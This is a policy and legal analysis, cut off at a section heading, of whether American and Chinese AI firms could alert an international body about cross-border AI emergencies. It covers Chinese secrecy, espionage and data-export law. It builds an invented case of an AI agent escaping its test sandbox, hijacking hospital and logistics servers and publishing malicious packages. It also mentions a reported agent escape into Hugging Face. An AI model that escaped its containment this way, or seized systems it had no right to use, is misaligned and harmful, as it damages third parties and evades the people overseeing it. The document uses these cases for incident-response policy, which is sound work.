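# Data-export restrictions and national intelligence laws: can AI firms in rival states report emergencies to an international body?

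## What an AI alert would contain and which laws it would meet

Several areas of law determine whether an AI developer in Beijing or San Francisco may tell an international body that one of its systems is causing harm abroad. Legislators wrote most of these laws with other concerns in mind, such as spies, weapons plans or foreign courts exercising power over domestic companies. Depending on what the warning contains, the laws may let the firm send it at once, require it to first ask its home government (that of the state where it has its headquarters), or forbid it to send the warning.

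An alert is a short, urgent report from an AI firm that an AI system has caused, or may soon cause, serious harm across borders. The receiving body is the international organisation or joint office that the alert goes to. The alerting channel is the standing set of contacts and forms, together with the rules on who may pass an alert on to whom.

An alert could help people abroad protect themselves. It may also prevent a misunderstanding, since an attack on German servers from a Beijing company's machines looks much like an operation by the Chinese state. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Christopher LaRoche has made this point about China and the United States. He says the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice, so one could mistake a technical event for an attack.

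### What counts as an emergency

Definitions of an AI incident vary widely in scope. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, include any event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm such as injury, disrupted infrastructure, infringed rights or lost property. A hiring tool that unlawfully rejects applicants would qualify, but would not require an urgent alert. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. They note that incidents can escalate into emergencies, but leave emergencies out of their study.

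*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh, researchers at the think tank IAPS, gives a narrower definition. The event must endanger life or property "in a way that requires an urgent large-scale response", which excludes slow problems such as a model whose performance gradually degrades. The paper's examples are an autonomous system that malfunctions, stolen model files that spread across global networks, and a compromised AI system that attacks critical infrastructure in several countries.

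An alert also requires harm that crosses a border or is about to. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado argue that thresholds can isolate the incidents that need cross-border coordination, provided it is clear what counts as an incident and who holds which data at each stage. *Incident reporting*, a proposal for a system between the United States and China, suggests disruption of critical infrastructure for more than an hour as one such trigger. An engineer can apply this rule without legal advice. But it would miss an AI agent that has got into a power company's network and not yet disrupted anything, which is probably when a warning would be most useful.

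### Alerts, shared lessons and reports to regulators

Firms already pass on safety information in other ways, and the law treats these differently. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) is a set of workshop slides built around the practice of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that American AI developers founded. The slides describe information sharing as a continuing exchange in all directions among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, for the purpose of collective learning. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated authority within a fixed window after the event, so that the authority can exercise oversight. The slides distinguish both from incident response, which is the work of containing the damage and recovering from it in real time.

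A firm sends an alert to an official recipient, as it would a regulatory report, but the alert's purpose is incident response. Karson and Koh call such a message a "notification" because "reporting" suggests a legal duty, and the channel they propose is voluntary. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* also lists routine information sharing and incident notification as separate functions.

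| | Information sharing | Regulatory incident reporting | Emergency notification (an alert) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing harm abroad |
| Timing | Continuous | After the event, by a deadline | Within hours, on incomplete facts |
| Recipient | Other developers, researchers, governments | A designated authority | A receiving body, which passes it on |
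| Legal footing | Usually voluntary | Often a duty | Voluntary, unless a state makes it a duty |

Regulatory reporting is the best developed of these practices. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The reports include a timeline, the harm, the chain of events and an analysis of the root cause. In China, providers of generative AI that detect illegal content or misuse must promptly stop it and inform the competent authorities, according to an earlier edition, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications*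 (2025). Wei and Heim found in July 2025 that China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, but California has had one in force since January 2026.

None of these duties helps much with an alert. Two days is a long time when malicious software is spreading, and a duty to inform its own regulator doesn't give a firm the right to inform anyone else. Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and found that few serve both learning and accountability, because people report less freely to an agency that can fine them. A firm that expects its alert to reach a prosecutor will include less in it. The Forum also warns in its slides that information-sharing schemes should not trigger reporting obligations by accident, and a firm's lawyers would surely ask whether sending an alert abroad starts a reporting deadline at home.

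### An invented alert in four layers

In this invented case, a firm is testing an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on computers by itself, inside a sealed environment. At 02:10 on a Tuesday, the agent gets out through a flaw in a widely used server program that has no fix yet. It takes over servers at a hospital group in Germany and a logistics company in Brazil, and uploads two malicious packages to a public software library. The firm notices at 09:40 and shuts the agent down, but programs the agent left behind keep spreading. The case has two versions, which differ only in whether the firm has its headquarters in Beijing or San Francisco.

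| Layer | What the firm could send |
|---|---|
| 1. Notice | The firm's name; the times of escape and discovery; severity ("high, still spreading"); the countries affected; a telephone number with someone always at the other end |
| 2. Protective indicators | Internet addresses of the captured servers; names and version numbers of the two malicious packages; signatures by which a scanner can recognise the programs left behind |
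| 3. Cause and logs | An account of the escape; a description of the unpatched flaw; the agent's full activity log, which includes messages and account details of about 2,000 users, because the firm had copied real conversations into the test |
| 4. Model detail | Results of tests of the agent's hacking ability; the model's architecture; its weights, the numbers learned in training that allow whoever holds them to run the model |

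The notice has to arrive first, ideally within an hour or two of discovery. Its readers, the duty officer at the receiving body and the national computer emergency teams in Germany and Brazil, need to know that something is happening, that it is probably an accident, and whom to call. The invented agent reached two countries in under eight hours, and existing diplomatic equipment is poorly suited to that speed. Karson and Koh point out that the defence telephone link between Washington and Beijing requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call.

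Protective indicators are nearly as urgent, and they go stale quickly because addresses can change within a day. They are useful to hosting companies, the operators of the software library and anyone who defends a network. They are effective only if they spread widely, including to defenders in states that the firm's home government regards as rivals, and no drafting can remove that difficulty. A receiving body that kept the indicators confidential would make them almost useless.

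The third layer contains the description of the flaw and the logs, which have different readers. The maker of the server program needs the description at once, but hardly anyone else should see it before a repair is ready, because each additional reader would learn how to break into every unrepaired server. The logs can be sent later, since investigators would want them over the following days or weeks, and the firm could strip out most of the user data in the meantime. Much of the information to be reported under the EU code, including the chain of events and the root cause, also belongs in this layer.

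Details about the model matter to a few specialists, such as evaluators at government AI institutes, who would have to judge over some weeks whether other systems could do the same thing. Test results would give them most of what they need. Having the weights would help them by letting them rerun the escape in a laboratory, but they could also run the model for any other purpose, without the firm's safeguards. A sensible firm would leave the weights out of any alert, and the example includes them to show the most a receiving body might ask for. Some material about a model is harmless to share. *Incident reporting* proposes attaching a model card, a description of a model's abilities and limits that developers often publish anyway.

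Developers already exchange some of this material routinely, at least within one industry body. The Frontier Model Forum's channels cover threats (including technical indicators of an attack), vulnerabilities, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, which correspond fairly closely to layers 2, 3 and 4. Sending such material across a geopolitical divide in an emergency raises legal questions that like-minded firms can mostly avoid when sharing among themselves.

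### Four kinds of law

Data-transfer and secrecy rules limit what may leave a country based on what the data describe. Chinese law protects "important data", whose leak could harm national security or the economy, and protects "core data" more strictly. A separate Chinese law covers state secrets. The EU restricts exports of personal data, and since April 2025 a US rule has limited bulk transfers of sensitive personal data to China and a few other states.

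Export controls apply to technology as well as physical goods, so an e-mail can be an export. The United States and China both require licences before certain technical information goes to foreign recipients. American law also covers "deemed exports", in which a firm releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States.

Blocking statutes protect a state's authority against other states by forbidding people and firms from complying with certain foreign demands, or giving information to foreign authorities, without permission. For instance, China's Data Security Law requires official approval before anyone gives data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency.

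Intelligence and secrecy-order powers apply directly to the firm. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support state intelligence work (compelled assistance) and to keep what they learn of it secret. In the United States, the FBI can demand certain customer records by national security letter and can usually impose a secrecy order, which forbids the recipient to reveal the demand.

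For a firm that has an alert to send, a law's subject matters less than what the law requires the firm to do. Some rules forbid disclosure outright. If an official has classified a fact as a state secret, a private company cannot apply for permission to share it with foreigners, however urgent the case.

Many more rules, including most export controls and blocking statutes, require a permit, and their effect on an alert depends on how long the permit takes. A permit that arrives after six weeks would still be somewhat useful for sharing details of the model, because evaluators work slowly. It would come too late for sharing the addresses of captured servers, and for information that urgent, a permit rule has the same effect as a ban if no office can respond at night.

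Rules that compel a firm to help its government need not stop an alert. They may give the home government a copy before the receiving body has one, or give an intelligence service access to the firm's later correspondence with that body. Foreign recipients who suspect this may trust the alert less, even if it is accurate. A single statute can also combine several kinds of rule. For example, an intelligence law can require a firm to open its files and forbid it to disclose that it has done so.

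As of early December 2026, no publicly known neutral, multilateral channel takes alerts directly from firms in both China and the United States. The closest alternatives fall short. Wei and Heim describe an OECD monitor that collects incidents from press coverage, volunteer databases that anyone can add to, and a United Nations advisory group's call for a global reporting system, which nobody had built by mid-2025. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the American and Chinese presidents agreed on an incident channel in September 2026, but that channel is for governments. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, is at most a candidate to be the receiving body.

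National preparations are also limited. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries on public evidence up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for notifying others of risks across borders, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. Specialists do, however, consider information sharing important. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what AI security most needed. Trusted systems for sharing threat intelligence and incident reports ranked second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter the theft and sabotage of AI assets. These two priorities may conflict, because the states a government most wants to deter may be the ones its firms would have to warn.

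## Three views on whether firms in rival states could report to a common body

Most published proposals for sharing information about AI incidents between the United States and China have governments contact each other and give companies a minor role. Few writers have directly asked whether a firm could itself alert a common body. Writers on the subject take one of three positions, or would have to, given their other arguments: that only governments can report, that firms can report directly if the message is narrow, or that rivalry would keep any shared channel from working, whatever the law allows.

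### Only governments can report

The argument starts from the government's power over the firm at home. Suppose the Beijing developer in the example needs official permission to tell foreigners about its escaped agent, and China's intelligence service can require its help. The duty officer who reads the notice then cannot tell whether officials delayed it, shortened it or wrote parts of it. The San Francisco developer can probably protest more loudly, but the US government can also direct a company overnight. MacCarthy and Schonander recount in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) that on June 12, 2026 the US government ordered the developer Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable from public use.

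If the state stands behind the message in any case, it may as well sign it. A developer can report that its agent got out by accident, but only the state can vouch that nobody in government ordered the attack, which is what officials in Berlin or Washington would most want to know. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, quote Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who expects designated contact points and emergency procedures between the US and Chinese governments to clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis.

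Nobody seems to have published the argument in so strong a form, but several authors propose routing notices through governments, mostly for practical reasons. Karson and Koh want a channel between civilian agencies in only two countries, because having few parties makes coordination easier and keeps out competing political agendas. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which companies, universities and safety specialists hold much of the knowledge about frontier risks, while governments hold the authority to manage a national crisis. Xiao, also at Tsinghua, would begin with emergency contact points between agencies and connect the experts to them.

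Some of these plans give firms a supporting role. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, which also suggested the one-hour trigger for disrupted infrastructure, would have governments report within 48 hours through existing national contact points. Developers from both countries would then review the reports in a joint working group. Godek and Elmgren would include industry representatives in the subgroups of their standing dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander would link technical experts in the two governments' agencies, perhaps with a commitment to contact each other between meetings when something urgent happens.

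The channel the two presidents agreed on in September follows the same model. The White House and the Chinese State Council both call it a "bilateral communication channel" in statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House says it is for "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, while the State Council says "AI incidents". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the November summit in Shenzhen that a new dialogue would create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes pointed out that the public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Lim and Kok count the absence of private companies among the gaps in the plan.

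The example shows two weaknesses in this arrangement. A government that used the full 48 hours would deliver the protective indicators after most of them were out of date, and a line between Washington and Beijing doesn't reach the hospital group in Germany or the logistics company in Brazil. Governments could solve the second problem by sending their alerts to a common body, and the brief foresees an international institute that would coordinate reporting later.

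Problems inside each government are harder to fix. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither state yet has an institution that combines the technical capacity to evaluate models with national-security authority. A notice might therefore pass through several offices before it reached someone who could both understand it and send it. Karson and Koh concede that domestic incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, and a ministry can forward only what its firms have told it. They would start building a channel anyway, arguing that it takes time and costs little.

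### Firms can report directly if the message is narrow

No published work appears to make this case in full for American and Chinese firms, but it is a reasonable one. Legislators aimed their restrictions mainly at data sets, technical designs and disclosures demanded by foreign courts. The notice in the example involves none of these, so a firm that volunteers only the fact of its own accident arguably falls outside the restrictions. The protective indicators are less clear-cut, though they mostly describe malicious files and other people's servers. The firm would hold back the cause, the logs and the model detail until officials had approved their release.

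The precedent is software security, where an engineer who finds a flaw in a widely used program normally reports it to its maintainers, wherever they live, without going through a foreign ministry. Tools also cross between rival states. Xiao cites a case in which an OpenAI agent escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and defenders reportedly contained it with help from an open model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. The parallel is loose because the model was already public and nobody in China had to send a warning.

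Reporting duties in the two countries are also becoming more alike. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, compares California's law, New York's notification window of about 72 hours and China's requirement to report serious incidents rapidly. It finds that they share the principle that companies must not conceal such events, and suggests a standard definition of a critical incident. A common definition would help staff on duty decide whether to report an incident. However, these laws only require firms to report to domestic authorities.

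The closest thing to official support came from American officials, who, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, floated asking American and Chinese labs to "police themselves" and share information. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that self-policing is insufficient after the recent incidents and calls for an "AI red phone" between the two governments. That is a good objection to leaving safety to the labs, but a weaker one to emergency alerts, because a firm can warn a hospital without regulators doing any less.

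Speed is the best reason to let firms send alerts themselves. At 09:40 only the engineers who have just shut the agent down know what happened, and each office between them and the receiving body adds delay. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports an extreme case in which, experts from both countries warn, an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. Two ministries could hardly relay a company's message in that time, though a president might not believe the company unless its government confirmed the message.

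A report that starts narrow may also not stay that way for long. The duty officer will ask which servers the agent has captured, then how it got out. Each honest answer will be more detailed than the last, and the law is more likely to restrict those details. The firm would need a caller who knows when to stop answering, which is hard for an engineer to judge during an emergency. Its home government might also resent learning of the accident from foreigners and find a way to punish the firm, even if no statute forbade the call.

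Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who recommends "sharing limited information about AI misuse or safety incidents" alongside official communication channels. Support for such narrow messages does not imply support for firms sending them.

### Rivalry defeats any shared channel

Chris McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* gives the fullest American statement of this doubt. McGuire led policy on China and AI at the National Security Council under President Biden and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations. Writing before the Beijing summit of May 2026, McGuire saw little willingness in the Chinese government to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety. McGuire argues that Beijing worries more about falling further behind than about terrorists getting dangerous models,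 and that it values safety talks as a way to gain access to American technology. At the two governments' only AI dialogue under Biden, in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts to outline shared risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats, who complained about export controls on chips.

McGuire traces China's attitude partly to its view of arms control, which Chinese military strategists have described as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages. China also never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. American and Soviet negotiators had achieved nothing substantive before that crisis, but nine months after it they signed an agreement on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Rather than wait for an AI disaster to have the same effect, McGuire proposes "maximum pressure" through tighter export controls, which would widen the American lead from about eight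 months to eighteen or twenty-four. McGuire argues that Beijing would then have reason to want limits on American systems, and would keep its own promises for fear that Washington would detect a breach and retaliate.

This argument concerns agreements that would constrain what China builds. McGuire accepts that the two countries share an interest in keeping dangerous models from non-state actors, and would allow a dialogue limited to safety. Applying the argument to alerts requires extending it. A government that sees safety talks as a source of technology might search incoming alerts for technical detail and treat its own firms' alerts as leaks. American officials who expected this would hesitate to let anything beyond the notice itself reach a body with Chinese staff.

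The Chinese version reverses the roles. An August 2026 post on Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with state broadcaster CCTV, said that the "control" Washington proposes is "an attempt to make China accept an order partly defined by American companies". Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) describes the account as one that often signals official thinking. The post demanded that the United States first prove that its own companies are subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. The Center for American Progress quotes a passage in which the writers ask whether Washington should investigate its own companies before it asks China to disclose risks.

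East View Press' *AI for good* quotes Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations as saying that the US government sees leadership in AI as central to its global position. Li calls talk of a "China threat" a tactic that some Americans often use. Analysts at China's Fudan University trace American restrictions from measures against particular firms, such as Huawei, to export controls that reach steadily further beyond American territory. Someone who accepts this account would expect a Chinese firm that reports an escaped agent to give its opponents a reason for the next restriction. Reporting detailed test results would be worse, since they would also show how capable the model is.

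The firms themselves have taken sides. *2028* (2026), by Anthropic, an obvious source of alerts, says that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) replied that the company was advising Washington on how to contain China's AI sector. In September three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. Lim and Kok report that China rejected the accusation as groundless. An alert from any of these companies would therefore go to readers who already distrust the company.

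People who favour a channel reply that it doesn't depend on trust. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman says that the two sides in the long-running unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua have shared interests but don't trust each other. Sun makes the same point about an alert system, which requires the two sides only to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, who were in Shanghai and Beijing to present the American case on loss of control, deny in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026) that working together on such risks is a concession. MacCarthy and Schonander object that McGuire treats the dialogue as an arms negotiation, in which each side gives something up. They want each government to share information because doing so serves its own interests.

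This reply works well for alerts, because an accurate list of captured servers helps the German hospital even if the sender got nothing in return. But it is easier to explain why a state would want to receive alerts than why it would let its firms send them. The Center for American Progress suggests that the Chinese leadership probably fears a runaway model from an American lab more than one from its own labs. If so, China has a strong interest in receiving alerts from American labs but a weaker interest in letting its own firms send them.

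The history of hotlines is the best evidence for the pessimists. Washington and Moscow used theirs dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks, but Karson and Koh recall that calls on the line between Washington and Beijing went unanswered after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after the air collision near Hainan in 2001. China left the separate defence line unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the balloon incident of 2023. These were political confrontations, and a technical accident might go better. But all these lines connected governments, so the failures also count against the idea that alerts are safest in government hands.

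### Where the views part

Six questions divide these positions. The table sets out what one would have to find for each to gain support.

| Disputed point | Favours governments as senders | Favours firms as senders | Favours the view that rivalry defeats any channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law restrict the content? | Even the notice needs official clearance | The notice, and ideally the indicators, fall outside secrecy and export rules | Officials treat every AI accident as sensitive, whatever the statutes say |
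| Does the recipient count as a foreign authority? | Blocking statutes cover bodies that states run | They cover only foreign courts, police and regulators | Officials stretch the term when relations worsen |
| Can the state capture the reporter? | It can alter or delay alerts without outsiders noticing | It can read alerts but can't easily falsify them | Intelligence services use the channel to collect secrets or mislead |
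| What does the record show? | Warnings got through when the state sent or approved them | Firms warned foreigners directly and suffered no penalty | States punished firms that gave warnings, or ignored the warnings |
| Would both states accept a common recipient? | Yes, if only governments take part | Yes, even if it hears from firms | Each rejects any body that the other hosts or leads |
| Can permission come in time? | An office clears or forwards alerts within hours | Firms need no permission for the notice, or obtain it in advance | Officials withhold permission in a crisis |

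The answer may differ for each layer of the alert. A lawyer could well conclude that a firm may send the notice directly but must send the activity log through a ministry. The first two views would then each be right about part of the alert.

Evidence that a state can rewrite its firms' messages would also undermine the notice more than the indicators. A hosting company that receives the address of a compromised server can look for the malicious program there, so it can use the information even if it distrusts the firm and its state. It has no comparable way to check the notice's statement that the escape was an accident.

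The findings in the last column mostly concern how officials behave, so a favourable reading of the statutes could not refute the rivalry view. An alert that got through while relations were bad would be much stronger evidence against it than one sent while they were improving. The bilateral channel may soon provide such a test, since CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that new American curbs on AI chips were already straining relations days after the Shenzhen summit.

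A practical change in how firms get permission may do the most to narrow the disagreement. If an office in each capital could clear a notice within an hour, at any time of day, it would matter much less to the German hospital whether the firm or the ministry sent it.

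## Does an alert count as restricted data? Data-transfer and secrecy laws

A lawyer for the Beijing developer would have perhaps an hour to decide whether the company may send the alert. The lawyer would sensibly start with the state secrets and espionage laws, which can carry prison sentences, then check the rules on protected classes of non-personal data, and then those on the personal information in the activity log. Chinese law forbids little of the example alert outright, but several of the legal tests depend on words such as "interests" or "important", and officials may decide what those words cover only after the alert has been sent.

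### State secrets and work secrets

The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines a state secret as a matter with a vital bearing on national security and interests, "identified by legal procedures", that only a limited number of people may know for a given time. These matters can include science and technology, and every enterprise has a duty to guard state secrets. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) notes that the revision, in force since May 2024, kept the original definition. The requirement for legal procedures helps the developer, because a sensitive fact becomes a state secret only when someone with the authority to classify it does so.

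The authority to classify information as a state secret lies mostly with government. The National Administration of State Secrets Protection's *Provisions on the Management of State Secret Classification* (2025) allows central and provincial bodies to classify at all three levels of secrecy and large cities at the lower two. They may delegate this power to organisations that regularly produce secrets. Nobody may classify trade secrets, matters the public needs to know widely, or information whose spread is already beyond control. The last exclusion would make it hard to classify the addresses of the captured servers, since the victims in Germany and Brazil can see them too.

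Two other provisions could cause problems for some firms. If an organisation that handles state secrets produces material on an official secrecy list but lacks the power to classify it, it must protect the material at once and ask a higher body to decide. The same applies to combined data that reach a sensitive level of precision or scale, even if no list mentions them. Either rule could apply to a developer with a defence contract, most likely because of the results of tests of the agent's hacking ability, but probably not to one with only commercial customers. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* finds that the 2024 changes mainly affect government agencies and enterprises with access to state secrets.

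The revised law also covers "work secrets", which are unclassified but could do harm if they leaked. Article 64 requires state bodies and related entities to protect such information when they produce or obtain it while carrying out their functions. Geotechnopolit's *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that the duty binds officials and compares work secrets to the American category of "controlled unclassified information". It concedes that the term is ambiguous and that later rules could extend the duty to businesses. Even so, the discovery by the developer's own engineers at 09:40 is hardly a work secret, because no agency produced it. A ministry official's remarks to the firm that afternoon might qualify, so the firm would do well to leave them out of its follow-up messages.

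### Whether a warning could be espionage

The National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) is harder to rule out. Its definition of espionage includes illegally handing over secrets, intelligence, or any other material "related to national security or interests". Hogan Lovells' *China amends the Anti-Espionage Law* (2023) warned that the revision left key terms undefined. An official could claim that news of a Chinese AI agent inside a German hospital relates to China's interests.

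A&O Shearman's *The revised PRC Counter-Espionage Law* treats this as a smaller change than it seems, because even before 2023 courts could punish someone for disclosing unmarked items if they knew, or should have known, that the items related to national security or interests. That makes the revision somewhat less worrying, but not the law as a whole.

The offence also requires that the disclosure be illegal. Where the recipient is an ordinary foreign organisation, a Chinese firm commits the offence only if that organisation instigated or funded the disclosure, or the two acted "in collusion". An unprompted telephone call to warn a receiving body fits this wording badly. A standing alerting channel is slightly riskier, because the firm has agreed on forms with a foreign organisation in advance and answers its questions, which a hostile investigator could call collusion. That accusation would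 be hard to sustain if the Chinese government had publicly approved the channel.

The uncertainty is worse because the ruling comes after the disclosure. When a possible crime depends on whether something was a state secret or intelligence, Article 38 has the secrecy authorities decide that during the investigation. Individuals are also at risk. For espionage that falls short of a crime, the law allows up to 15 days' detention and a fine, normally of no more than 50,000 yuan (about $7,000). An engineer on the night shift may reasonably refuse to take that risk to help a hospital in another country.

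### Core data, important data and the export assessment

The National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) covers any record of information, so it covers the whole alert. Its highest category is core data, which concern national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's lives or major public interests. The next category is important data, which the law leaves to official catalogues. A national body coordinates a general catalogue, and regions and ministries prepare more specific ones. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, describes important data as information about particular fields, groups or regions, or of a certain accuracy and scale, that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health and safety if compromised.

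Firms share the work of identifying important data with government departments and regions, but it is unclear who is responsible for what. Article 2 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (2024) requires data handlers to identify and declare important data. It also provides the first of two relevant exemptions. If no department or region has told a handler that its data are important, or announced this publicly, the handler need not apply for an export assessment for them as important data.

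Sacks, Zeng and Webster (2024), in *Moving Data, Moving Target*, found that specialists read this article in two ways. On the more generous reading, a firm may treat its data as unrestricted unless officials have said otherwise. On the stricter one, it must still search its own files for important data and declare what it finds. A regulation in force since January 2025 repeats both duties. Sacks, Zeng and Webster suspect that the mixed message is intentional. Tom Nunlist, an analyst of Chinese policy interviewed by Patrick Body, also thinks the firm must start the process, and adds that nobody knows what would count as "dragging your feet".

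The generous reading seems better on export, because the second sentence addresses export specifically. A developer that has heard nothing could therefore send the notice without an assessment, and probably the indicators too. Its position would be weaker if it had long suspected that it held important data and never declared it. *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Cory, 2026) reports the regulator's position that the transfer regime mainly covers important data and personal information, and that other data may leave the country freely.

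The cause of the accident is harder to classify. If Chinese banks run the server program that the agent exploited, a description of the unpatched flaw would help an attacker break into them, which is close to the harm that defines important data. China also has separate rules on software vulnerabilities. Details of the model might come under an industry catalogue, since Cory notes that guidelines in force since April 2025 cover high-technology data, including "key software". It is unclear whether that term includes an AI model's weights, and Cory expects the classification of training and model data to become an important policy tool.

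If the data are important, the procedure is clear but very slow. The firm applies through the provincial cyberspace office, and the national office decides. The file must include a self-assessment and the contract or other legal document planned with the foreign recipient. Under the 2022 rules, translated in DigiChina's *Outbound Data Transfer Security Assessment Measures*, the provincial office has five working days to check that the file is complete, and the national office has seven to decide whether to accept it. The assessment itself then takes up to 45 working days, according to Allen & Overy's *Cyberspace Administration of China announces the measures for security assessment*, which advises applying at least 60 working days ahead. A guide that Lin Xia co-wrote puts the whole process at a minimum of 57 working days, or more than eleven weeks, and longer if the file needs correcting.

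A firm that skips the assessment risks a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan, or up to 10 million in serious cases, under the Data Security Law's liability chapter. Managers can face fines of up to 1 million yuan, and the authorities can revoke the firm's licence. But an approval lasts three years, so a firm could in principle seek one before any accident.

### The users in the activity log

The log in the example contains messages and account details of about 2,000 people, which brings in the Personal Information Protection Law. The March 2024 provisions decide what paperwork an export needs by counting the people whose information a firm has sent abroad since January 1. These are the rules for firms that do not run critical infrastructure:

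| People affected since January 1 | Ordinary personal information | Sensitive personal information |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10,000 | No filing | Standard contract or certification |
| 10,000 to under 100,000 | No filing | Security assessment |
| 100,000 to under 1 million | Standard contract or certification | Security assessment |
| 1 million or more | Security assessment | Security assessment |

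If nothing in the log is sensitive and the developer has exported little else that year, it can send the file without any of these procedures. But people tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts, and Chinese law treats health and financial account information as sensitive. The developer would then need either a standard contract with the receiving body or certification, and it couldn't arrange either in a morning. Article 4 exempts information that the developer collected abroad and only processed in China, provided that the developer has mixed no domestic personal information or important data into it.

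The second relief is for emergencies. A firm may skip all three procedures where sending personal information abroad is really necessary "to protect the life, health and property safety of a natural person". Patients whose hospital has lost its computers clearly qualify. The Brazilian logistics company is not a natural person, so its losses would not count, although its employees' losses might. The wording does not require the endangered people to be Chinese, or to be the people whose data the firm sends.

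The necessity condition is harder to meet. The hospital needs the server addresses and the signatures of the malicious programs, but it would be difficult to argue that it needs 2,000 strangers' conversations. The emergency relief could cover the account details of a few users if the agent was using their passwords to spread, but not much more. Cory points out that neither the provisions nor later guidance specifies who judges necessity, or by what standard. The relief does not cover important data, however urgent the case.

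Article 10 of the provisions preserves any duties of notice, consent and impact assessment that other laws impose. The Personal Information Protection Law waives consent in an emergency that threatens life, health or property, but it does not waive the impact assessment. The developer would do better to remove the user data, since the law does not apply to properly anonymised information. That would leave the technical account of what the agent did, which investigators want most.

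### New duties since late 2025

China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on January 1, 2026. Cory reports a new category of severe violations, for which firms can be fined up to 10 million yuan and can lose their licences, and responsible individuals can be fined up to 1 million yuan. The amendments also extend the law to any activity overseas that endangers China's cybersecurity. They do not ban alerts, but they increase the penalties a firm risks if it misjudges the existing rules. Detailed rules on certification took effect the same day, completing the third route for exporting personal information.

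A reporting duty that began in November 2025 may affect the alert more directly. According to Chambers, network operators must report incidents above a certain severity to the local cyberspace office within four hours. A breach that affects one million people meets that threshold, as does any breach of important or core data. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to tell their sector's regulator and the police. It is unclear whether an accident whose damage occurs abroad would qualify. If it did, the Beijing developer would have until 13:40 on the Tuesday to give the authorities its contact details and an account of the incident and the harm so far. A fuller analysis of the cause would be due within 72 hours.

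The home government would therefore often have much of the alert's content within hours. Officials could then try to stop the message to the receiving body, but the firm could also ask them whether the notice counts as important data. If the official on duty replies that nobody regards it as such, the firm can rely on Article 2 with more confidence.

### The American rule on bulk data

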